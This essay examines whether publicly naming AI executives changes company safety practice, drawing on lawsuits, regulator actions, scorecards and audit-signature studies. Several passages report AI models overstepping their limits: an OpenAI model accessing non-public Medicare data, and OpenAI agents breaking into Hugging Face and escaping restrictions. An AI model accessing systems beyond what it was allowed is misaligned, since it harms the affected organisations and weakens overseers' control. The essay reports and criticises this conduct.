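Altman's apology gave critics something to use later. In September, Eby called on him "to be good to his word" and settle with the victims, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). But in the published apology, Altman made only a general promise to prevent future tragedies. He offered no compensation and set no deadline, so it would be hard to show that he had broken his word.

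### What the suits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. They alleged that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because a report to the police would have exposed how many violent conversations took place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). On 2 September another 30 plaintiffs, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued the same defendants.

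These complaints added an allegation about Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whose team handles public relations and political relationships. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and Lehane's team overruled them. One complaint, from a teacher, alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman "ratified" it. Lehane is not a defendant.

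OpenAI disputes this account of how it made the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations factors had played any part.

Kwon disclosed more in his reply about OpenAI's lines of responsibility than the company had in its earlier statements about the shooting. O'Leary's letter described a process but not the people involved, whereas the accusation against Lehane led Kwon, a senior executive, to say which teams handle these cases and who supervises them. This doesn't mean that Kwon made the decision, and he did not say who had. Getting this information is a small benefit of naming someone, even if the plaintiffs named the wrong man.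 If they did, however, their mistake has damaged Lehane's reputation.

The teacher's complaint makes its claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff thinks something is true but does not know it first-hand. Outsiders suing a company often have to plead this way because they need the company's documents to learn who made a decision, but must first allege enough to avoid dismissal.

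### Did OpenAI deliver what it promised?

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. The province wants damages, including the cost of a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) presents the suit as showing that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports a somewhat different claim, that the company has not meaningfully engaged with Canada and the province on safety since the shooting.

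Sharma had made a different complaint earlier that month. In a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), she said that the commitments of Altman and O'Leary had "yet to be matched by meaningful action for the people most affected". Her complaint is mainly about help for survivors, so it could apply even if OpenAI had kept every promise in O'Leary's letter. Eby says that OpenAI walked away from mediation with the victims. The company did not immediately respond to The Canadian Press about that claim, though Kwon had said that week that it would continue to engage in good faith. In its reply to the province's suit, OpenAI said it was continuing its safety work.

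Nobody has published the evidence that would settle whether the reforms are real. The police could help by publishing how many reports OpenAI has sent them since February and how quickly each arrived. If the number rose after the new criteria took effect, the change would reach level 3.

### What a named defendant adds

When it hired lawyers in July, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it would pursue OpenAI "and its decision-makers". Suing a person as well as a company has several practical effects in an American court.

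Naming an executive as a defendant affects discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Anyone with relevant documents may have to produce them, but only the parties to a case have to answer written questions and requests to admit facts. An executive who is a defendant must also search their own papers. In Musk's suit over OpenAI's restructuring, which names Brockman, entries from Brockman's private journal became evidence. OpenAI said Musk had quoted them out of context. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents about the decision not to call the police.

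Naming an executive can also help plaintiffs obtain that executive's testimony. American courts often protect the most senior executives from questioning unless they have first-hand knowledge that nobody else can supply. An executive accused of personally approving the decision at issue has a harder time claiming that protection. But the advantage is limited, because plaintiffs can also question people they have not sued. Sutskever was not a defendant in Musk's case and still had to give sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal.

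Third, naming an executive may increase the damages, although the company would pay most of them. The September plaintiffs want punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. In California, a court can generally impose these on an employer for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it or ratified it. The plaintiffs use one of these terms when they allege that Altman "ratified" the decision, perhaps chiefly to increase what OpenAI has to pay.

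Altman could also be personally liable, but not because of his position alone. California holds officers responsible for wrongs they direct or take part in, not for everything their company does. This is close to Thompson's view that critics should judge people by their own contribution. Even an officer who loses may not have to pay, because Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, lets a company cover the costs of an officer who acted in good faith.

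### Why the plaintiffs may never get that far

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In a motion quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company says that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and that local courts are best placed to judge them. It adds that the witnesses and records are in the province.

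Some of them are, but the people who read the conversations in June 2025 worked for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. The province prefers California, and Sharma has argued that the alleged decision was made at the company's headquarters there. The province also has a financial reason for its preference, since American courts may award victims more, as Engadget notes. Discovery would also be narrower in British Columbia, where a plaintiff can usually question only one representative of a company before trial. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the families would have to start again, and the public might wait years to learn what Altman knew.

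The law is also uncertain. Kyla Lee, in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real. The plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI had a duty to warn people it had never dealt with, and that a warning would have prevented the killings eight months later. They would have to prove both against OpenAI even if they had never mentioned Altman.

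In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its case depends less on who decided what. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT despite serious risks to users. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes the other allegations on information and belief. An executive's public statements are easy to prove, so a case about marketing relies less on leaked documents. Florida must still show that the statements were misleading.

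### Character.AI and the Raine case

Two earlier suits over teenagers' deaths also named executives, and both companies changed their products before any court ruled on the executives' conduct.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She alleged that they had knowingly released a dangerous product. The defendants contested her claims, and the founders asked the court to dismiss the case against them.

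Character.AI announced new safety features around the time the suit became public, and that December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. The biggest change came in late October 2025, when the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Outsiders can test this with a teenager's account, so it counts as level 3. Garcia and the defendants, including both founders, agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms.

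Naming the founders is unlikely to have produced the ban. Both had left Character.AI for Google before Garcia sued and could no longer give orders at the company. When Character.AI explained the ban, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The company had reason to prefer that explanation to admitting that grieving parents had pressured it into the ban, but the dates make the explanation plausible. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and two senators introduced a bill to keep minors off them the day before Character.AI announced the ban.

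Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Their son, who was 16, had killed himself that April after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. Their complaint alleges that Altman himself overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model Adam used, so that OpenAI could launch it a day before a Google event. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was working on parental controls. It released them about five weeks later, before it had filed its answer to the complaint. Parents can see whether the controls exist, so this is another level 3 change, but the controls help only if parents turn them on. Altman also wrote publicly about teenagers' safety in September, on the day Adam's father testified to the Senate. At the end of 2025 the case was still under way in a California court, according to Asianet Newsable's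 *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*.

These companies mostly made changes within weeks of a lawsuit being filed or after a regulator began asking questions. If personal liability had driven the changes, one would expect them to follow rulings that put an executive at risk. Publicity about a child's death would explain the timing whether or not the complaint named an executive. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have introduced parental controls as quickly without the allegation about Altman, because no similar suit against the company left him out.

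The problems with the two products were also easier to fix than the one at Tumbler Ridge. A company can add parental controls and keep nearly all its customers. Reporting more conversations to the police, however, invades the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them will stop using the product.

### An order that follows the executive

Regulators can impose a duty that stays with a person when he changes jobs, a remedy that private plaintiffs rarely seek. The FTC did this in its case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. In 2020 a hacker stole the details of about 2.5 million Drizly customers. The FTC alleged that Drizly and Rellas had been alerted to the company's security problems in 2018, when an employee posted company credentials online and intruders used them. It alleged that Rellas still failed to put a senior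 executive in charge of data security.

Drizly and Rellas settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in January 2023. It required Drizly to delete data it did not need and run a proper security programme. It also bound Rellas personally. If he later runs another business that collects information from more than 25,000 people, or becomes a senior officer responsible for security at one, he must make sure it has a security programme.

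This partly answers the objection that a company can escape blame by getting rid of one person. Uber, which had bought Drizly, shut it down in 2024, but Rellas's duties remained in force. The FTC can also name an executive more easily than a private plaintiff can, because it may obtain an order against someone who had the authority to control the unlawful conduct, even if he did not take part directly. An AI executive with the final say over releases would plainly have that authority.

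Christine Wilson, one of the commissioners, supported the case against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas. She thought the agency was substituting its own judgement about a company's priorities for its managers' judgement. A chief executive has many risks to manage, and an order about one may lead him to neglect another. There is little public evidence about whether the order changed anything Rellas did later. The order does show that a regulator can write a duty that follows an executive from one company to the next. An AI version might require an executive to maintain independent safety testing at any developer he runs.

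### Who pays under the AI laws

The main laws on advanced AI penalize developers, and none fines an executive merely for running a company that breaks the rules.

| Law | Who pays | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
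| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | The model's provider | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. The Next Web put OpenAI's value in April at $852 billion, so a $1 million fine would be about a millionth of that, and an executive with a small stake would hardly notice his share of the loss. The maximum European fine is large enough to matter to shareholders.

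None of these laws was written for a case like Tumbler Ridge. SB 53, for example, covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that governments should have required AI companies to report violent threats instead of letting them regulate themselves.

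Proposals to hold individuals liable appear to be rare. In 2024, an early version of California's SB 1047, another of Senator Wiener's bills, required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed the perjury clause after industry objected, and the governor vetoed the bill. The GUARD Act, the Senate bill on companion chatbots, set criminal fines for any person who knowingly offers minors certain harmful chatbots. In American law "person" covers both companies and people, so prosecutors could in principle use such a clause against an executive. Sharma's proposed change to Canada's Criminal Code is about charging companies.

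A signed certificate would help critics more than a larger fine would, because it would identify in advance who answers for a safety claim. Critics would not have to wait for a whistleblower or guess from an organisation chart. But companies might choose someone expendable to sign, as the pharmaceutical firms in Braithwaite's study did when choosing who would risk jail. To prevent this, SB 1047's early text would have required the signer to be the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

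### Jason Kwon in Sydney

Legislators can also question executives without accusing them of anything. On 6 October 2026, Kwon appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

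Altman declined to appear. Kwon began by apologizing and admitted that the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he told the committee OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI has said that no personal health records were involved.

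OpenAI had changed its practice before making this verbal admission. Kwon said the company now notifies victims even before it fully understands an incident, and monitors models in real time during tests. The week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The state can confirm when it received that message, so the change reaches level 3, though only one incident supports that rating.

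Critics had directed their anger over the delay mostly at OpenAI, and the company changed its practice without Altman having to answer for it in person. That counts against the idea that a developer will change only if someone embarrasses its chief executive. But OpenAI was dealing with a government that was considering new regulation and reviewing whether the hack had broken Australian law. The attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI an earlier reason to watch its models more closely.

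Kwon also told the committee that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment, which had troubled the company's staff for years, had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". The committee had no way to check this figure. It would be far more than the share given to OpenAI's old team for controlling superhuman AI, which insiders told Farrow and Marantz was 1% to 2%, but alignment may cover a much wider range of work than that team did.

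## Criticism of companies, and of the heads of other AI developers

In Australia, OpenAI apologised and began warning victims sooner, although Altman never appeared. Google DeepMind and xAI allow a closer comparison, because critics complained that both had published safety documents late or not at all. In each case, some critics directed their complaints at the company's head. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind let a spokesperson answer. Elon Musk of xAI dismissed the complaints as censorship once they grew more serious. Both companies later published more about their models, but laws on the subject were coming into force around the same time.

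### A letter to Demis Hassabis

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as governments had helped to test them. TIME reports that on 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who heads the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental" and a card would follow when the model was ready for full production. Days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

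On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics accused the company of breaking its public commitments. A week later Google published a short model card, and on 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific test results. The article may have led Google to publish sooner, but Doshi had already promised a card, so the criticism may have affected only the date.

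These documents were therefore already public when PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, published its open letter on 29 August. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) carries the names of 63 members of the parliaments and assemblies in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. They address Hassabis as "you" and remind him that he expects human-level AI within about five years, but they attribute every broken promise they describe to Google.

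PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters nearby, in London. This makes the case more useful for comparison than most, because critics usually choose the worst or most stubborn offender. Other developers had done much the same as Google. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

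Google's spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments. Neither TIME nor Nolan reports a reply from Hassabis himself. Google also told TIME, after previously declining to tell reporters, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and to three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received it only after the public did. This admission made Google look worse, so the company probably would not have volunteered it without the letter and a reporter asking about it.

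### What Google published afterwards

The signatories made three demands, and Google has gone some way towards each.

| Demand | What Google did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Count a model as deployed once the public can use it | Said in November 2025 that it assesses the risks of a new frontier model for its "first external deployment", which governs testing and not publication | 2 at most |
| Set a timetable for publishing safety reports | Published a detailed report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, but no results with an upgrade three months later | 3 for one model |
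| Name the outside testers of each model, with dates | Named some for Gemini 2.5 Pro when TIME asked, and left most of them unnamed for Gemini 3 Pro | 1 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is much fuller than the card that provoked the complaints. It gives results in five areas of risk and explains why Google judged the model safe to release. In cybersecurity, for example, the model solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set of hard problems and none of 13 in a newer set. The Stack linked to the report in its coverage of the launch, so readers could check the company's claims immediately. However, Google does not name who did most of the outside testing, referring only to "third party evaluator(s)".

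In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on a problem. The upgrade scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new safety results. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, asked why on behalf of the Midas Project. A spokesperson replied that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by the November tests, and that Google had also done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the upgrade turned out to be running on that model. The new model's card had only brief summaries of the tests for severe risks, which thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called better than nothing but "rather unacceptable".

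The letter is a weak explanation even for the improvement in November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter. OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5 that same month, although no parliamentarians had written to Altman about his company's late documents. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025. Google would probably have documented Gemini 3 Pro much as it did even if PauseAI UK had chosen another company.

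### Two hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) quotes his demand that the company's "management, directors, and employees" immediately stop their reckless actions. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

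Trazzi asked for less, and he asked Hassabis by name. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company in the West and China did the same, Dazed reports. Hassabis could have made that statement in one sentence. Trazzi appealed to what he believed Hassabis had hoped for when founding DeepMind, and one of the London strikers later wrote that he did not think he had presented Hassabis as a villain. This approach is close to the reintegrative shaming that Braithwaite recommends.

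But the demand asked only for a statement. Even a clear yes would have been a level 1 response, and would not have bound DeepMind to anything until all its rivals agreed. By the following July, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, was welcoming chief executives' "recent gestures" towards coordinating a pause, though he named none of them and did not credit the strikers. Reichstadter's demand could not test the value of naming either, because Anthropic would have had to close its main business to meet it.

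### xAI's late safety framework

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too. In February 2025 it published a draft framework consisting largely of placeholders, and it gave itself until 10 May to finish it, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. It missed the date. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, spread the news through TechCrunch. Both articles open with Musk's name, as nearly all articles about xAI do, but they fault the company.

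The criticism became sharper and more personal in July, when xAI released Grok 4 with no account of its safety testing. Researchers Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected publicly, and Marks called the launch "reckless", Futurism reports. Fortune (2025) contrasted the release with Musk's record of publicly calling AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigning for stricter regulation. An executive would probably find such a charge hard to deflect because it relies on his own statements. xAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

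Five weeks later, on 20 August, xAI (2025) published a finished framework and its first model card. By then, critics had pressed the company for months and Musk for weeks. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had asked xAI for a stronger framework and published test results. The European duties had taken effect on 2 August. The order of events would make sense if Musk acted out of shame, but it would make equal sense if the company was preparing for regulation.

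xAI's framework had less effect than its publication suggested. The company had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it does not believe. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could object to the release on these grounds only because xAI had published the score, which it had not done for Grok 4 in July. The next model she mentions, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

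The law had a clearer effect. In a version of its framework dated two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with the act. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who used evidence up to early June 2026, found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. xAI issued another version at the end of that month.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

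At the end of 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced such images of women and children. In May, Wiggers had already mentioned a report that Grok would undress women in photographs on request, and it still did so after eight months of occasional bad press.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded a reply by 9 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that on 9 January xAI limited the image tool on X to paying users but left it open to everyone in the separate Grok app. The prime minister's office said this merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service". The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

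Ofcom then opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and in severe cases a court can block the service. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. By 15 January X had announced restrictions that applied to paying users too. Ofcom welcomed the restrictions and continued its investigation (Ofcom, 2026).

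Musk conceded nothing publicly. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that he complained of censorship. Newswav reports that he said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and appeared to blame "adversarial hacking" for the images.

The dates suggest that X was responding to regulators. It made its first change on the day of Ofcom's deadline and its second within three days of the formal investigation. The second change also depended on local law, because X stopped Grok from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis only "in those jurisdictions where it’s illegal". If X had acted out of embarrassment, it would have had little reason to leave the feature on elsewhere. However, its ban on editing real people's photographs in this way was not limited to those places, so legal risk may not explain everything. Advertisers,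 users and app stores could also have objected, independently of regulators.

In October 2026 Ofcom was still issuing updates on Grok. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) also describes X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. Critics have no comparable way to require quarterly figures from Musk.

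### A founder who welcomes the fight

Skeel expected shame to work on directors who need the good opinion of other directors, and van Erp adds that an offender has to care what the audience thinks. Musk controls his companies, and many of his supporters dislike the officials and journalists who criticise him, so the criticism may even raise his standing with those supporters.

For the invented executive from earlier, ignoring the critics cost $1m, his share of the company's losses, and fixing the lapse cost $3m. If a public attack is worth $0.5m to him, because he enjoys it or gains supporters from it, ignoring the critics now costs him only $0.5m, so naming him makes him less likely to fix the lapse.

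A fine works differently because the company pays it. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the company, and a regulator will fine it $300m if it ignores the lapse. Including the $100m of lost business, ignoring the lapse would cost the company $400m, of which his share is $40m. Fixing it still costs the company $300m, of which his share is $30m. He saves $10m by fixing the lapse, far more than he gains from the argument. A founder with a large stake therefore has a strong reason to avoid a large fine, even though he is harder to embarrass into an expensive change.

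Naming Musk could still be worthwhile if the campaign is trying to persuade someone else. A minister may find it easier to act against a famous billionaire than against an obscure subsidiary, and voters may follow the case more closely. The risk is that the dispute becomes about Musk, and his supporters defend a product they would have condemned if a stranger had made it.

### How the scorecards work

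Scorecards apply company-level criticism to a whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June from published documents and a survey sent to the companies. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Seven outside reviewers graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

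The rankings can make a change look larger than it is. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but only 0.07 points on a four-point scale had separated them in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Both the panel and the list of indicators had changed since then. xAI's failing grade is more informative about the company than its three-place drop.

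Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies now took part, after almost no interest at first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) puts the number at five of nine. Five of eight had answered for the December edition, so participation had stopped growing. Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

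Some of the institute's requests were met. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) asked Google DeepMind to publish its whistleblowing policy in full, as OpenAI had done after media reports. By December Google DeepMind had shared details of its policy, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own soon. The institute cannot claim all the credit, because another campaign, *Call on AI Companies*, had made the same request of the whole industry. The institute also asked Meta in December to complete its survey, and Meta did. These are small concessions, and the last is partly circular, since the institute counts answering its survey towards a company's grade.

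The companies moved the other way on more demanding commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. A separate scorecard, described in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), showed that developers were withholding key information. Low grades may persuade a company to answer a questionnaire or publish a policy it already has, but there is no sign that they have delayed a model.

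Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model, because their customers add the safety controls. Several of the reviewers are also campaigners, so a company can dismiss a bad grade as the judgement of its opponents. It is harder to dismiss a tracker this way, because a tracker compares a company's promise with what the company has published.

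### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The Midas Project, which OpenAI later subpoenaed, published a tracker of the Seoul signatories' compliance in February 2025, just after the deadline they had accepted for publishing their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise.

Microsoft and Amazon had both published frameworks that month, and METR included them in its list of twelve in March. Neither company's chief executive had been a prominent target. Meta also had a framework by then and later expanded it. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks, but complained that the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent.

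These were level 2 changes, and a shared promise with a deadline seems to have been enough to produce them. xAI, which had the most famous leader in the group, met the same deadline with a draft full of placeholders. The companies probably differed in how willing they were. Microsoft and Amazon sell to large businesses and governments that expect such documents. Mistral, like them, escaped personal criticism, but it still had no framework in METR's index late that year.

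### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, two senior people, both quoted by Gallagher, defended the decision under their own names. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, repeated the company's argument about competitors, telling TIME that they were "blazing ahead".

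Critics nevertheless blamed Anthropic or its circumstances. Gallagher writes that voluntary commitments fail because companies write the rules and judge their own compliance, and she expressly denies that the people involved are negligent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers told Anthropic to reverse the change and made much the same complaint about three of its rivals. Neither blames Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Midas Project, by contrast, had devoted a whole part of its compilation on OpenAI to Altman's integrity.

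Anthropic's leaders may have avoided personal blame because the company announced the change and gave its reasons, which left critics with little concealment to uncover. The company may also have benefited from goodwill that Altman had lost. Criticism of the company had not restored the pledge by July 2026, when the reviewers were still asking for it back. Hardly anyone seems to have tried blaming Amodei, so the case cannot show whether that would have worked better.

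### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI made its largest concessions of 2026 after its own models misbehaved. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After further incidents in September, it said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

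The shelved release comes close to level 3 because outsiders can see that OpenAI has not released the model. They cannot check the pauses in training and have to rely on the company's statements. Either step is a much larger concession than those staff had obtained when they named executives, which were dropping a legally weak exit clause and withholding a political donation.

Official scrutiny may have strengthened OpenAI's resolve. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into the break-in, and that the Federal Trade Commission had begun examining several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But the August pause came before Hawley's inquiry, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since it could not be sure of controlling the systems it was training and another attack could have brought lawsuits or regulation.

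Critics named Altman throughout these months. The published reasons for the pauses and the shelved release don't refer to these critics, though a company would be unlikely to mention them anyway. OpenAI's actions matched what had gone wrong. It stopped the kinds of work in which agents had escaped their limits, and it held back a model that had failed a test of staying within its limits.

### Signatures at the White House

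On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

The executives who signed went on record individually without being accused of anything. At Seoul, companies had made the promises, and the British parliamentarians had to write to Hassabis about Google's commitments. If one of the six companies now fails to appoint an auditor, critics can quote the executive who signed on its behalf. However, Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose framework gives the chief executive the final decision on releases, so Brockman may not have the authority to keep the promise.

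A joint promise can also replace a stricter personal one. The accord asks for less than Altman had pledged earlier in September, and OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling the accord.

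## What happened in other industries when individuals were named

Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord, but nobody can observe what those companies would have done without the signatures. Every AI case has this problem, because there are few leading developers and each has faced several pressures at once. Accounting and surgery offer better evidence because regulators in those fields began publishing individuals' names on known dates. Researchers could therefore compare the results with earlier years or with people the change did not affect. Such a study is called a natural experiment because it relies on a change in rules or events, rather than on the researcher choosing whom to affect.

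### Auditors who had to sign

Auditing is the closest test of whether naming a person adds anything to naming the company. Accounting firms have long signed their audits of listed companies in the firm's name, but in Britain and the United States they did not identify the partner who led the work. Regulators later added the partner's name as well as the firm's.

Britain required audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before, using indirect measures of audit quality. Abnormal accruals fell. These are the part of a company's profit that rests on estimates and that its ordinary business does not explain, and a large figure may mean that managers have manipulated the accounts. Companies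 also became less likely to reach an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees rose significantly. The improvement in quality generally remained when they compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

American regulators took longer to act. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors of listed companies, first suggested requiring the lead partner to sign the audit report in 2009. Large investors supported the idea. Accounting firms, whose partners the rule would name, replied that partners already guarded their reputations. They also raised the problem of many hands, arguing that naming one partner would give the false impression that a single person was responsible for a team's work.

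The board compromised. Under the rule it announced in December 2015 (PCAOB, 2015), the firm names the partner on a separate form, which it may file up to 35 days after the audit report appears. The report still carries only the firm's signature. The rule took effect on 31 January 2017.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose significantly and auditors finished sooner in the first year of the rule requiring audit partners to be named. But the study compared that year with the year before, and audits might have improved in 2017 without the rule.

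### Separating the rule from the trend

Difference-in-differences is a method for subtracting such trends. The researcher takes the change in a group that the rule affects and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that it does not affect. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Errors per 100 audits, before | Errors per 100 audits, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner newly named | 12 | 9 | −3 |
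| Partner already named | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −1 |

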